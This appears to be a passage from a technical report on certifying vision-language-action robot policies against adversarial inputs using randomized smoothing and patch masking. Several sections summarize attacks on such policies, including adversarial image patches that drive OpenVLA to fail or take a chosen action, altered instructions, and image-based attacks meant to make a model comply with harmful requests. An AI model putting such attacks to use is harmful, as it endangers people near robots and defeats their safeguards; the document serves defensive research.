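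The bound for that case is this report's own derivation, not a published theorem. It assumes that, among noisy copies of the image in question whose true command is not base-forward, the judge labels at most a fraction e as base-forward. It also assumes independent draws, as Clopper-Pearson does. It assumes nothing about how the judge labels true base-forward outputs. At worst the judge gets all of those right, so that none of its errors cancel out:

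q ≤ p + (1 − p)e

p ≥ (q − e) / (1 − e)

With q = 0.55 and e = 0.2, the bound is 0.4375. Base-forward may therefore have no majority, so the majority formula gives no certificate, although Theorem 4.2 would give one. The bound holds for any number of commands, and it is safe to use an upper limit on e because a larger e lowers the bound. A majority certificate is possible only if e is below 2q − 1, which is 10% when q is 0.55 and 60% when q is 0.80.

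The table compares the three bounds at σ = 0.5, treating q as a lower bound that already allows for sampling error.

| q and e | Uncorrected (Theorem 4.2) | Symmetric errors (Theorem 4.1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.05 | 0.80, radius 0.42 | 0.833, radius 0.48 | 0.789, radius 0.40 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80, radius 0.42 | 1.00, radius unlimited | 0.75, radius 0.34 |
| 0.55 and 0.20 | 0.55, radius 0.06 | 0.583, radius 0.11 | 0.4375, no certificate |

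When the judge is accurate, the worst-case bound reduces the certified radius only slightly. The symmetric formula can give an unlimited radius even when the judge is wrong a fifth of the time, which is a reason to distrust the formula.

The runner-up form of the radius can sometimes give a positive radius for the last row. Suppose the judge assigns 15% of the outputs to each of three other commands, and correctly labels at least 80% of the outputs that belong to each command. Each of the three then has a true share of at most 0.15/0.8, or 0.1875. Using 0.4375 for the winner and 0.1875 for the runner-up gives a radius of 0.18.

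### Estimating the judge's error rate

To use the worst-case bound, the developer has to measure e on outputs from noisy images:

1. Fix the judge, its prompt and the noise level.
2. Run the policy on fresh noisy copies and find the true command for each output, by hand or with the robot's own controller.
3. Keep the outputs whose true command is not the expected winner, and count how many the judge labels as the winner.
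4. Compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on that rate.

Suppose the judge mislabels 6 of 300 such outputs as base-forward. The observed error rate is 2%, but the upper bound on the true rate e, at a failure probability of 0.001, is 5.9%. In the corridor example, where base-forward had a lower bound of 0.801, the corrected share is 0.789 and the radius falls from 0.42 to 0.40. The total failure probability is at most 0.002. Even if the judge made no mistakes in 300 outputs, the upper bound on e would be 2.3%.

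*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ingredients to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Feng and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, then tighten the passing threshold to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. Their test relies on a normal approximation, and they suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for very small label sets or rare failures. A robot certificate with α at 0.001 probably needs these exact bounds. Feng and colleagues also found that changing the prompt changed the judge's error rates, and they warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and measure its errors.

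Lee and colleagues simulated the judge with 30% and 10% error rates on 1,000 test answers, and used another 200 labelled answers to correct its scores. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true score, except at a few values, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction for more than two categories uses a table of how often the judge mistakes each category for every other. A policy with 20 commands would need 380 separate error rates, and there would be few examples for estimating the rates of rare commands. The worst-case bound needs only one rate for each winning command, but it gives a smaller radius.

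The developer could also label the certification outputs by hand. Lee and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of human labels is better used directly or to correct a judge. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two model answers, using the labels directly gave a more precise estimate for all seven judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge was more precise. Robot commands should be easier to read than preferences between model answers, but this is a guess. Labeling 1,000 outputs per image by hand is practical only for a small test set.

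### Errors that change with the noise or the image

A judge that reads clean outputs well may do much worse on the outputs that smoothing produces. Noise can make a policy write broken or rambling text, and the judge may tend to read such text as base-forward. An error rate measured without noise would then be too low.

The error rate can vary between noisy copies of one image without invalidating the bound, because the formula uses the average over those copies. Variation between images is a more serious problem. Suppose a judge mislabels 2% of non-winning outputs as the winner on average over 100 images, but all the errors occur on five images, where the rate is 40%. If the measured share on one of those five is 0.65, the true share could be as low as 0.417. Correcting with the average rate would give 0.643 and a false certificate.

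*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses the same problem in content moderation. If a judge makes more mistakes on the items that carry the most weight in the estimate, error rates from an unweighted sample give the wrong correction. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating errors separately for groups such as short and long responses. A robot developer could group by command, noise level and type of scene, but a certificate for one image depends on the error rate for that image, so the safest method is to label a separate batch of noisy outputs from the same image.

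If the developer certifies a clean image in advance, the judge's errors on attacked images don't matter, because the smoothing theorem needs only the true vote share on the clean image. If the robot certifies images as they arrive from the camera, an attacker may already have altered them. An error rate measured on clean images may then understate the judge's errors, and the attacker could look for images that confuse the judge.

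### Policies that sample their output

The smoothing theorem still applies if the policy samples its output tokens. The vote share then averages over both the image noise and the policy's random choices, and CERTIFY works as before if the policy samples independently for each noisy copy.

Reusing one random seed for all the copies can break the guarantee. In an extreme case, a policy always returns base-forward with half of the possible seeds and always returns base-stop with the other half. Any single seed then gives a unanimous vote and a large radius, even though each command's true share is 50%. A certificate from one seed is valid only for a robot that always uses that seed. The copies must also not affect one another, so the developer has to clear the policy's conversation history between runs.

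Sampling a command from the policy's probabilities can give a much smaller radius than always taking the most probable command. Suppose the policy gives base-stop a probability of 70% on every noisy copy. If it samples, base-stop gets about 70% of the votes, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is at most 0.26. If it always takes the most probable command, base-stop gets all 1,000 votes and the radius is 1.23. Sampling can give the larger radius when base-stop is very likely on a few copies and narrowly behind on the rest. The developer should choose one method before certification and use the same method in operation.

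### Exact matching, constrained decoding and language-model judges

Exact matching accepts an output only if it is identical to a command on the list, so it never misreads a command but can reject almost every output. In *PGN*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation model with four actions: forward, left, right and stop. They compared its outputs with an expert's actions in 500 recorded runs. For one version, 11.61% of outputs matched the expert's action exactly, and 23.18% matched after a program had extracted the action from the text. Two later versions wrote out their reasoning before the action. None of their outputs matched exactly, but about 62% matched after extraction. These scores measure agreement with the expert, so they don't show how often the extraction misread an output.

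If a robot stops whenever it can't read an output, exact matching on one of those later versions would give a unanimous vote for stopping. The certificate would be valid and have a large radius, but the robot would never move.

More tolerant parsers recover these votes. *VLN-MME* (2025) describes one that looks for an action field, ignores stray symbols around it, and strictly checks that the action is valid. Other parsers pick the command closest in meaning. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), a language model converts both the output and the permitted actions into vectors, and the program picks the permitted action whose vector points in the most similar direction. Such a parser needs a minimum similarity, or it will match even nonsense to a command. Typo correction needs a rule for ties. For example, the cut-off output base-turn-left is five characters short of both base-turn-left-slow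 and base-turn-left-fast, and the developer should make sure it isn't read as the fast version.

Constrained decoding prevents invalid text. At each step, a program blocks every token that can't lead to a valid command. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) uses this method for a robot arm and leaves the relative preferences among the permitted tokens unchanged. The constraint applies only to the form of the output, and *JevSpawn* (2026) notes that a valid structure doesn't make a prediction accurate.

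Blocking tokens one at a time can also change which command wins. Suppose a policy starts its output with "base" 60% of the time and "gripper" 40% of the time. After "base", it completes the command base-stop only 10% of the time and otherwise writes a sentence about the robot's base. After "gripper", it always completes gripper-open. Gripper-open therefore makes up 87% of its valid outputs and base-stop 13%. With token blocking, the policy must finish every "base" as base-stop, so base-stop wins with 60%.

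*Meta-Ctrl* (2026), which applies constrained decoding to robot plans, avoids this by weighting each token by the probability that the rest of the text will be valid. With exact probabilities, this weighting would restore the 87% and 13% in the example. Every noisy copy still produces one command, so no votes are lost, unlike when unreadable outputs are discarded after the vote. Either form of constrained decoding can have a valid certificate if the robot uses the same form. The command list should include a safe option such as base-stop, since the policy can no longer write that it doesn't know what to do.

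A language-model judge can handle text that follows no fixed format, but it requires another model call for every vote, and its error rate must be measured. Seferis and colleagues assume near-perfect accuracy for the judge in their content-moderation setup, and they report no measured error rate in the main text for Gemma 2, the model they used. If the robot itself uses a language model as its parser, no correction is needed, but every command is slower. For a short, fixed command list, constrained decoding or a strict parser is better.

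## Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

Before certifying a command, the developer chooses a noise level σ and the number n of noisy copies of the input. The certified radius is σ multiplied by Φ⁻¹ of the lower bound on the vote share. A larger σ increases the radius for a given bound, but it also hides more of the scene from the policy, which tends to lower the vote share. More copies tighten the bound, but each one requires another run of the policy.

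### The largest radius that n samples allow

Even if all n votes agree, the Clopper-Pearson bound is only α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this cap for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, along with the radius when 90% of the votes agree.

| Samples | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
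| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| no limit | unlimited | 0.64 |

When 90% of the votes agree, going beyond 1,000 samples increases the certified radius only slightly. When the votes are unanimous, the radius keeps growing with the number of samples, so extra samples help most on the images where the policy is most consistent. With nine samples or fewer, CERTIFY always abstains, because even a unanimous vote gives a lower confidence bound of at most 0.001^(1/9), which is below one half. Accepting more risk by raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the largest radius that 100 samples can certify only from 0.75 to 0.85.

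The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is slightly lower than it needs to be because a vote count can take only n + 1 values. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) corrects this with a random number w, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n), and with 100 votes the median radius rises from 0.75 to 0.78. The developer must draw w only once, because redrawing it until the radius looks good would raise the failure probability above α.

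### How much noise to add

Suppose the developer wants a radius of 0.5. The lower bound on the vote share then has to reach Φ(0.5/σ), which depends heavily on the noise level:

| Noise level σ | Lower bound needed | Fewest samples, if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.9999997 | 24 million |
| 0.25 | 0.977 | 301 |
| 0.50 | 0.841 | 40 |
| 1.00 | 0.691 | 19 |

In practice, it is therefore not possible to certify a radius several times larger than σ, however consistent the policy is. Increasing σ makes a target radius easier to certify, but only while the policy can still recognise the scene.

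With image classifiers, this advantage can run out quickly. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured the average certified radius of the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had released. CIFAR-10 contains very small photographs in ten categories.

| Images | σ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
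| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

With 10,000 samples, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 raised the average radius by 19% on ImageNet but only 2% on CIFAR-10. With 25 samples, the same doubling lowered the CIFAR-10 average from 0.119 to 0.111. Each noise level had its own classifier, trained for that level. A VLA policy that has never seen noisy images would probably reach diminishing returns at a lower σ.

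The noise level σ must be the same for every image. The theorem compares votes taken at the same σ, but if the robot picked σ separately for each camera image, an attacker's change to the image could also change σ. The developer can try several noise levels on development images, but should settle on one before certifying anything.

### How the radius shrinks with fewer samples

Seferis and colleagues derive a formula for the share of the average radius that survives when n is small. They start by replacing the Clopper-Pearson bound with a bell-curve approximation. If the true vote share is p, the lower bound is on average about

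p − z · √( p(1 − p)/n )

Here z depends on α. They use the two-sided value, 3.29 for α = 0.001, although CERTIFY's bound is one-sided and would need only 3.09. The radius from n samples is therefore roughly

R_n ≈ σ · Φ⁻¹( p − z · √( p(1 − p)/n ) )

The next step is to divide this by the ideal radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Using a simple algebraic approximation of Φ⁻¹ and keeping only the first-order term in 1/√n, they get

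R_n / R_∞ ≈ 1 − c(p) · z/√n

The noise level cancels out. The multiplier c(p) depends on the vote share, but they treat it as a constant 1.64 for shares above 0.7. If nearly all images have shares in that range, the same factor applies to the average radius, whatever the exact distribution of shares:

average R_n / average R_∞ ≈ 1 − 1.64 · z/√n

With α = 0.001, this gives 46% of the ideal radius at 100 samples, 83% at 1,000 and 95% at 10,000. Seferis and colleagues (2024) stated the result for shares above 0.8. They also worked out a harder case, in which the shares are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The multiplier is then 2, and 100 samples give only 34% of the ideal radius.

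The multiplier varies more than the derivation assumes. Calculated directly, it is about 2.5 at a share of 0.7, 1.7 at 0.8, 1.3 at 0.9 and 1.6 at 0.99. The value 1.64 is a reasonable average for a mix of images, but a poor guide to an image near the 0.7 limit. The formula also fails for very small samples. It gives a radius of zero at 29 samples, while 25 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.35 at σ = 0.5. For nearly unanimous votes, the formula predicts that the radius can grow by only about 6% beyond 10,000 samples, but the cap at σ = 0.5 rises from 1.60 at 10,000 samples to 1.91 at 100,000.

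A similar argument applies to certified accuracy, the share of images that get the right answer with at least a chosen radius. Since p(1 − p) is at most one quarter, sampling error lowers the bound on an image's vote share by at most about z/(2√n). An image loses its certificate only if its vote share is within that distance of the share required. Averaged over required shares between 0.5 and 1, the drop in certified accuracy is at most about z/√n, or 33 percentage points at 100 samples and 10 at 1,000.

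### Decisions where the votes are divided

Suppose a robot reaches a junction where the true vote shares are 60% for turning left and 40% for turning right. At σ = 0.5, the ideal radius is only 0.13. If the observed votes also split 60 to 40, CERTIFY abstains at 100 samples and needs about 250 to certify a radius. At 1,000 samples the certified radius is 0.06, about half the ideal, whereas the scaling law predicts 83% of the ideal.

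Divided votes are hard to avoid, even for a good policy. Vote shares change continuously as the image changes, because a small change in the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. If the robot approaches a person and the winning command changes from base-forward to base-stop, the view must pass through a point where the two leading commands are tied and the certified radius is zero. The exact tie may fall between two camera frames, but the frames on either side can still have small radii. More samples would measure those radii more precisely without making them larger.

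The same thing happens when a robot arm must decide whether it is close enough to an object to close its gripper. These moments may be a small fraction of all frames, so the scaling law could fit the average over a long run down an empty corridor but be badly wrong for the frames in which the robot decides to stop. A developer should therefore look at the distribution of vote shares at changes of command before using the law to choose n.

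### The experiments on refusing harmful requests

Seferis and colleagues tested the scaling law in experiments on refusing harmful requests. They took 40 requests from earlier work on attacks that use altered images to make a model comply, and used Gemma 2 9B as the judge.

The main experiment used LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and up to 10,000 samples. On average, the radius with 100 samples was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and about 50% of the radius with 10,000. The formula predicts 55% and 49%. For the smallest sample sizes, the measured radii exceeded the prediction. The average radius at 10,000 samples was similar to that of image classifiers.

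Certified accuracy fell less. With 80 to 100 samples, it was around 10% lower than with 1,000 and about 15% lower than with 10,000. Both drops are smaller than the theoretical limits.

Results for individual requests can differ greatly from the average. Of four randomly selected requests, three followed the predicted curve, but LLaVA mostly gave harmful answers to the fourth, so there was no refusal to certify. Seferis and colleagues point out that a few samples are enough to predict such a failure without running the full procedure.

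They repeated the experiment with several changes, using up to 1,000 samples:

- LLaVA with σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.00
- Llama 3.2, a model with 11 billion parameters, with σ = 0.50
- LLaVA with σ = 0.50 and a high-resolution image matched to the subject of each request

The scaling law described the results well in every case. Llama's vote shares were even closer to 1 than LLaVA's, which the researchers attribute to Llama's stronger safety training.

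These results support the formula for estimating sampling losses, but they provide little evidence about how a robot policy would vote under noise. A model can refuse a harmful request from the text alone, and in the original attack the image could be unrelated to the request. Noise on the image may therefore barely affect the refusal. A robot that has to decide whether someone is in its way depends on the image, so its vote shares could fall much further at the same σ.

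### Whether the loss is minimal

Seferis and colleagues describe the loss from using two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples as "minimal". In the workshop abstract, Seferis similarly writes that the reduction is possible "without much effect on the certified radius". Whether this is fair depends on the starting number of samples, which is usually 100,000 in research on smoothing. By the scaling law, cutting this to 1,000 reduces the average radius by about 16%, which many developers would accept. Cutting it to 100 reduces the average radius by about 53%.

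Reducing the number of samples from 10,000 to 100 roughly halved LLaVA's average certified radius. For the image classifiers at σ = 0.5, the same reduction left 55% of the radius on CIFAR-10 and 44% on ImageNet. Halving the radius halves the largest change that the certificate covers, so it is wrong to call the loss "minimal".

The number of samples should depend on the radius the robot needs. If the developer needs a radius of 0.25 and 100 samples give 0.38, a larger certificate has no practical use. But if the target is 0.5 at σ = 0.5 and 90% of the samples agree on a command, 100 samples are too few to certify that radius, while 1,000 are enough.

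### Time per command

A robot can process noisy copies in parallel because no copy depends on the result of another. Seferis and colleagues timed this on a machine with four A100 data-centre GPUs, each with 40 GB of memory. A vote with up to 50 samples took about 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single answer. It took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and about 38 seconds with 1,000.

SPOC's robot moves at most 20 cm per command. At the measured speed, a 100-sample vote takes 2.8 seconds, so the robot could drive no faster than 7 cm per second. With 1,000 samples per command, it would drive at about half a centimetre per second. A policy that has to issue five commands per second has 0.2 seconds for each, so a 100-sample vote would be 14 times too slow.

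Seferis and colleagues expect the time to halve if the number of GPUs doubles. Adding GPUs should help with 1,000 samples but not with 50, because a vote over 50 samples already takes about as long as one run of the model. A small service robot also cannot carry four such GPUs, so it would have to send its images to a server and wait for the reply.

A VLA policy might be considerably faster than these figures suggest, because a command such as base-stop takes only a few tokens, while LLaVA had to write an answer for each copy. A robot with a strict parser also doesn't need a second language model to judge the output. A smaller policy would be faster still, but how much faster is unknown.

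Smoothing is more practical when decisions are infrequent. A planner that chooses a subtask such as "pick up the mug" could take three seconds for each vote without slowing the robot much.

### Voting on the robot, certifying offline and stopping early

A developer can reduce the delay by using CERTIFY offline and PREDICT on the robot. With α at 0.001, PREDICT needs 11 votes if they all agree and more if they are divided. Eleven votes run in parallel take no longer than a single run.

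Offline certification can use many more samples because the command isn't needed in real time. At the speed measured for LLaVA, 10,000 samples would take more than six minutes per image, and 500 images would take more than two days. The resulting radii apply only to those 500 images. A developer can use them to compare policies or noise levels, but the robot has no certificate for a new image unless it also runs CERTIFY on that image.

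If the robot needs live certificates, it can save time by taking no more samples once the answer is clear. But if a developer recalculates the ordinary bound after every vote and stops when it looks good enough, the total risk of a false certificate would exceed α, because each check is another chance for a lucky run of votes to produce one. Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true vote share.

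One way to construct them is to update the interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. The update at 2^k votes gets a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities sum to α over all k ≥ 1.

In the other construction, a gambler bets on each vote. Each possible vote share p has its own game, with odds that would be fair if p were the true share. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each vote, divides the current total between the two outcomes according to the votes so far. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. If the gambler reaches 1,000 units in the game for some p, we can reject that p at α = 0.001.

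For example, a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.5 requires a vote share of at least 0.691. If all the votes agree, the betting method can stop after 25 votes, compared with 19 if the developer had fixed the number in advance. It needs the extra six because it lets the robot keep sampling when the result is unclear. If the votes are evenly split, around 120 are typically enough to show that the share is too low. With a true share of 0.65, just below the requirement, this would take nearly 3,000. A robot therefore needs a time limit, after which it treats the result as an abstention. It still has to choose the candidate command from a separate first batch of samples.

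Voráček tested both constructions on a CIFAR-10 classifier. To decide whether an image could be certified at radius 0.5, the betting method needed 531 samples on average and the power-of-two method needed 635. An earlier adaptive method, which tries four fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130, 2,670 and 4,623. These are all far below the usual 100,000 but still too many for a robot running at LLaVA's speed.

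A developer can stop sampling early when checking whether the radius reaches a target set in advance, but has no such stopping point when looking for the largest possible radius for each image.

### What noise does to policies with discrete actions

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* gives the clearest warning about task performance. Four agents on an 8 by 8 grid must each reach their own goal without colliding with the others. Each agent sees a 5 by 5 window around itself, with separate layers for obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. It can move in four directions or wait.

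The three policies trained without distillation reached about 95% to 97% of their goals on clean observations, compared with about 65% after smoothing at σ = 0.10. The drop was similar for policies trained to resist attacks. A σ of 0.10 is small by the standards of image classifiers, and the largest radius that could be certified at that noise level with the study's 500 samples was about 0.22.

The result may not carry over directly to a camera-based robot. The grid observation has only 75 values, each 0 or 1, and the network is small. A camera image has many neighbouring pixels that show the same object, so a large vision model can average out some of the noise. But the robot may need details that noise destroys, such as the edge of a glass table. In the grid world, one agent's mistake can also block the others, so the team's success rate falls faster than the quality of individual decisions.

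Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found a larger loss in Atari games, where the agent sees the screen and chooses from a list of actions. They used σ = 0.1 for Pong and Freeway and σ = 0.05 for RoadRunner. Smoothing an ordinary agent without further training lowered its average reward to 0.42, on a scale where its reward without smoothing is 1.00. Three agents trained to resist attacks scored between 0.87 and 0.95 without smoothing but only between 0.25 and 0.35 with it, so learning to resist small, deliberate changes evidently didn't make them tolerant of random noise.

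### Making a policy tolerate noise

The simplest remedy is to train the policy on noisy inputs at the noise level the robot will use. Sun and colleagues did this for two simulated walking and hopping robots with continuous actions. During training, they smoothed the policy by taking the median of its outputs on noisy copies of each input. The average reward was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary policy and 0.78 when they smoothed the ordinary policy only at test time. These robots received numerical readings instead of camera images, so the experiment didn't test whether noise hides visual detail.

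A developer can also train for a larger certified radius. The path-finding study uses a method called MACER, which penalises the policy whenever its estimated radius is below a target. The penalty for an observation is

max( 0, γ − (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) )

where γ is the target radius, and the vote shares p_A and p_B come from a few noisy copies. The penalty applies only when the winning action under noise matches the action on the clean observation.

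The results depended heavily on when the researcher applied this training. Applying it after ordinary training, using observations recorded from a finished policy, raised the average radius to 0.207. But without smoothing, the new policy succeeded only 57.5% of the time, because it reached situations that were missing from the recordings and had not learned what to do in them. Applying the penalty while the policy learned from its own runs kept the success rate at 95.0%, with an average radius of 0.141. This policy's success rate also fell to about 65% once it was smoothed, so the training didn't solve the problem for a robot that acts on the vote.

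VLA policies could fail in the same way, because they usually learn from recorded robot movements. Maximising the radius on those recordings could produce large certificates but poor task performance. Developers should therefore measure task success with the smoothed policy in control, as well as the radius on recorded images.

The policy does not need retraining if a denoiser, a separate network, tries to remove the noise from each copy before the copy reaches the policy. The smoothing theorem still applies because the denoiser and the policy together count as the base policy. The robot has to add the noise first and then run the denoiser on every copy, which adds some computation.

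Sun and colleagues put a denoiser in front of their Atari agent and left the agent unchanged. They trained the denoiser to reconstruct the original screen and to preserve the agent's estimates of future reward, so that it would keep the details needed to choose an action. The smoothed agent's reward rose from 0.42 to 0.99, almost the same as the agent's reward without smoothing. Under small attacks on the screen, the smoothed agent with the denoiser kept a reward of 0.82, while the one without it scored zero. Training took about 12 hours.

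They certified these agents with 100 samples and a failure probability of 0.05, using Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound than Clopper-Pearson. When all 100 votes agree and σ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 0.12, while Clopper-Pearson would give 0.19. A developer who copies their denoiser should keep the Clopper-Pearson bound from CERTIFY.

None of these experiments used a VLA policy. The remedies were tested on grid agents, Atari players and simulated robots with numerical inputs, and Seferis and colleagues report no noise training or denoiser for LLaVA or Llama. For an existing VLA policy, a denoiser is probably the easiest remedy to try first, because the developer can train it without changing a model that has billions of parameters. But Atari screens are much simpler than a cluttered kitchen, and a denoiser that removes a thin cable on the floor from the image could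 lead the policy to choose a wrong command with high confidence.

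## Checking which physical attacks the certificate covers

Most physical attacks change the image by far more than an L2 certificate covers. A sticker, a lamp or a slightly moved camera can change the image by many times the certified radius while the scene still looks ordinary to a person. A false instruction doesn't change the image at all, so a certificate for image changes doesn't cover it.

### The radius in pixels

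A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Changing every value by the same amount c gives a change of L2 size c × √150,528, or about 388c. A radius of 0.75, the most that 100 unanimous votes can certify at σ = 0.5, therefore covers a uniform change of up to 0.0019 per value, about half of one brightness step (1/255). The same radius covers a change of 0.5 to each of two values, which has an L2 size of 0.71, but not to three.

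A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of the image and contains 7,500 values. If the patch changes each value by 0.5, the L2 size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 58 times the certified radius. The certificate covers a sticker of that size only if it changes each value by no more than about two brightness steps, which a person would hardly see.

Adding more noise can't make the certified radius large enough. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the radius is at most 2.46σ, so a radius of 43 would need a σ of about 18. That is about 18 times the range from black to white, and noise that strong would hide the scene from the policy.

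Changes that look harmless are also large. A lamp that brightens every pixel value by 0.05 makes a change of size 19. If the camera shifts by one pixel, a vertical edge with a contrast of 0.5 that runs the full height of the image makes a change of size 13 on its own.

The radius applies to the image that receives the noise. Suppose the robot shrinks camera images from 768 by 768 pixels to 224 by 224 before adding noise. If shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, a radius of 0.75 covers changes of up to about 2.6 in the original image. Spread evenly over the respective images, both limits allow a change of only half a brightness step per value.

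An L2 certificate fits best when the attacker can alter the data between the camera and the policy. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* that attackers in the physical world often can't modify individual pixels. But an attacker who controls the data could replace the whole image, so an L2 limit of 0.75 is realistic only if a person or a tamper detector would notice a larger change.

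### What attacks do to VLA policies

Xu and colleagues tested patches of 50 by 50 pixels on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. OpenVLA, which uses one camera, completed 75% of its runs without a patch and no runs with a patch. Even a patch of random noise lowered its success to 53%. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also have a camera on the robot's wrist, and the researchers gave each camera its own patch. The last row of the table comes from *CertVLA*, which ran a pick-and-place task ten times on a physical robot.

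| Policy | Setting | Success without attack | Success with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | simulation, one camera | 75% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | simulation, two cameras | 97% | 35% |
| π0 | simulation, two cameras | 85% | 54% |
| π0.5 | physical robot, two cameras | 90% | 40% |

Xu and colleagues then retrained OpenVLA's image encoder on patched images. Task success under their own attack rose from 0% to 34%, but an older patch attack still reduced it to 22%.

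An attacker doesn't need to know the whole run in advance. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the first 40 frames of a run to design a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, then left it unchanged. With the patch in place, OpenVLA failed in 72% to 90% of runs, depending on the group of tasks.

Other work makes the patches more flexible. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), the patch appears at random positions and angles. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) studies patches attached to objects and examines whether attacks transfer between policies that generate actions in different ways. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker wants the robot to take one particular action whenever the patch is visible. For a robot with a command list, that could be base-forward or gripper-open.

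In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) altered OpenVLA's instructions as well as its images. The altered instructions used vague words for objects, wrong colours, negations or irrelevant added text. On average, OpenVLA failed in 40% to 82% of these runs, depending on the type of alteration. Every run failed with a patch on the robot's arm, and at least 96% failed when the image and instruction were attacked together. Some of the failures might have happened without an attack, since the researchers stopped each run after 200 steps, while Wang and colleagues allowed 220 to 520. The results table has no row for unattacked runs to compare against.

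Yan and colleagues also simulated sensor noise, including Gaussian noise, the kind that smoothing adds. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 led to failure in 48% of runs overall. That is about σ = 0.12 if they used the usual 0 to 255 scale and added the noise after resizing. OpenVLA failed in 19% and 21% of runs in two groups of tasks, close to what Xu and colleagues measured without noise, but in 87% of runs in the group that tests object recognition, compared with 12% without noise. A vote over many noisy copies might do better than a policy that acts on one, but the earlier examples used much more noise, with σ from 0.25 to 0.5.

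There is less evidence on lighting and textures. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which brightness changes made a policy significantly less accurate at handling objects. *CertVLA* tests adversarial textures on objects in simulation, but its main results include success rates only with the defence on.

The table sorts these changes by whether an L2 certificate with a radius of 0.75 covers them. The last column gives the type of guarantee designed for each change.

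| Change to the input | L2 size | Covered? | Guarantee designed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixel values changed by 0.5 | 0.71 | yes | smoothing with pixel noise |
| Patch of 50 by 50 pixels changed by 0.5 | 43 | no | masking |
| Texture over 100 by 100 pixels changed by 0.5 | 87 | no | masking, if the masks are large enough |
| Sensor noise at σ = 0.12 | about 46 | no | none of those below |
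| Every value brightened by 0.05 | 19 | no | smoothing over brightness |
| One sharp edge moved by one pixel | 13 | no | smoothing over camera angle or position |
| A changed word in the instruction | none | no | hybrid smoothing |

### How CertVLA masks a patch

*CertVLA* protects a policy by covering the patch. The attacker may replace the pixels in one connected region with anything, provided that the region fits inside a square of P by P pixels. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method tries a fixed set of square masks, each of which overwrites part of the image with a neutral value. The masks overlap enough for at least one of them to hide any permitted patch completely. For masks of side M placed s pixels apart, this requires

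P ≤ M − s + 1

For example, 75-pixel masks placed 38 pixels apart can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. A 224-pixel image needs five positions in each direction, or 25 masks.

The method has no information about which mask hides the patch, so it tests masks in pairs. It applies mask i and runs the policy to get an anchor action, A_i. It then adds a second mask j to the same image and runs the policy again to get A_ij. If mask j hides the patch, the image with both masks is identical to what it would be without an attack. So if A_i matches A_ij for every second mask j, it matches at least one action that the attacker couldn't influence.

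Continuous actions never agree exactly, so *CertVLA* has to decide how close is close enough. It measures the average difference d between two action chunks, dividing the difference in each coordinate by the largest one possible from the anchor's value. Some pairs of masks hide more of the scene than others and cause larger differences even without an attack. The method therefore records d for every pair on unattacked runs and takes the 95th percentile as that pair's normal scale, Q_ij. The score for a pair is

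z_ij = d(A_ij, A_i) / Q_ij

with a tiny constant added to Q_ij to prevent division by zero. An anchor is only as good as its worst score over all second masks. Suppose there are three masks, with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 2.4 for the first anchor and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 for the second. If the limit τ is 1.1, the first anchor fails and the second passes. The robot then carries out the second anchor's action, which the policy chose with only one mask on the image.

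The score for a whole run, which *CertVLA* calls an episode, is the smallest limit at which every call to the policy would have had a passing anchor:

S = max over calls, min over i, max over j of z_ij

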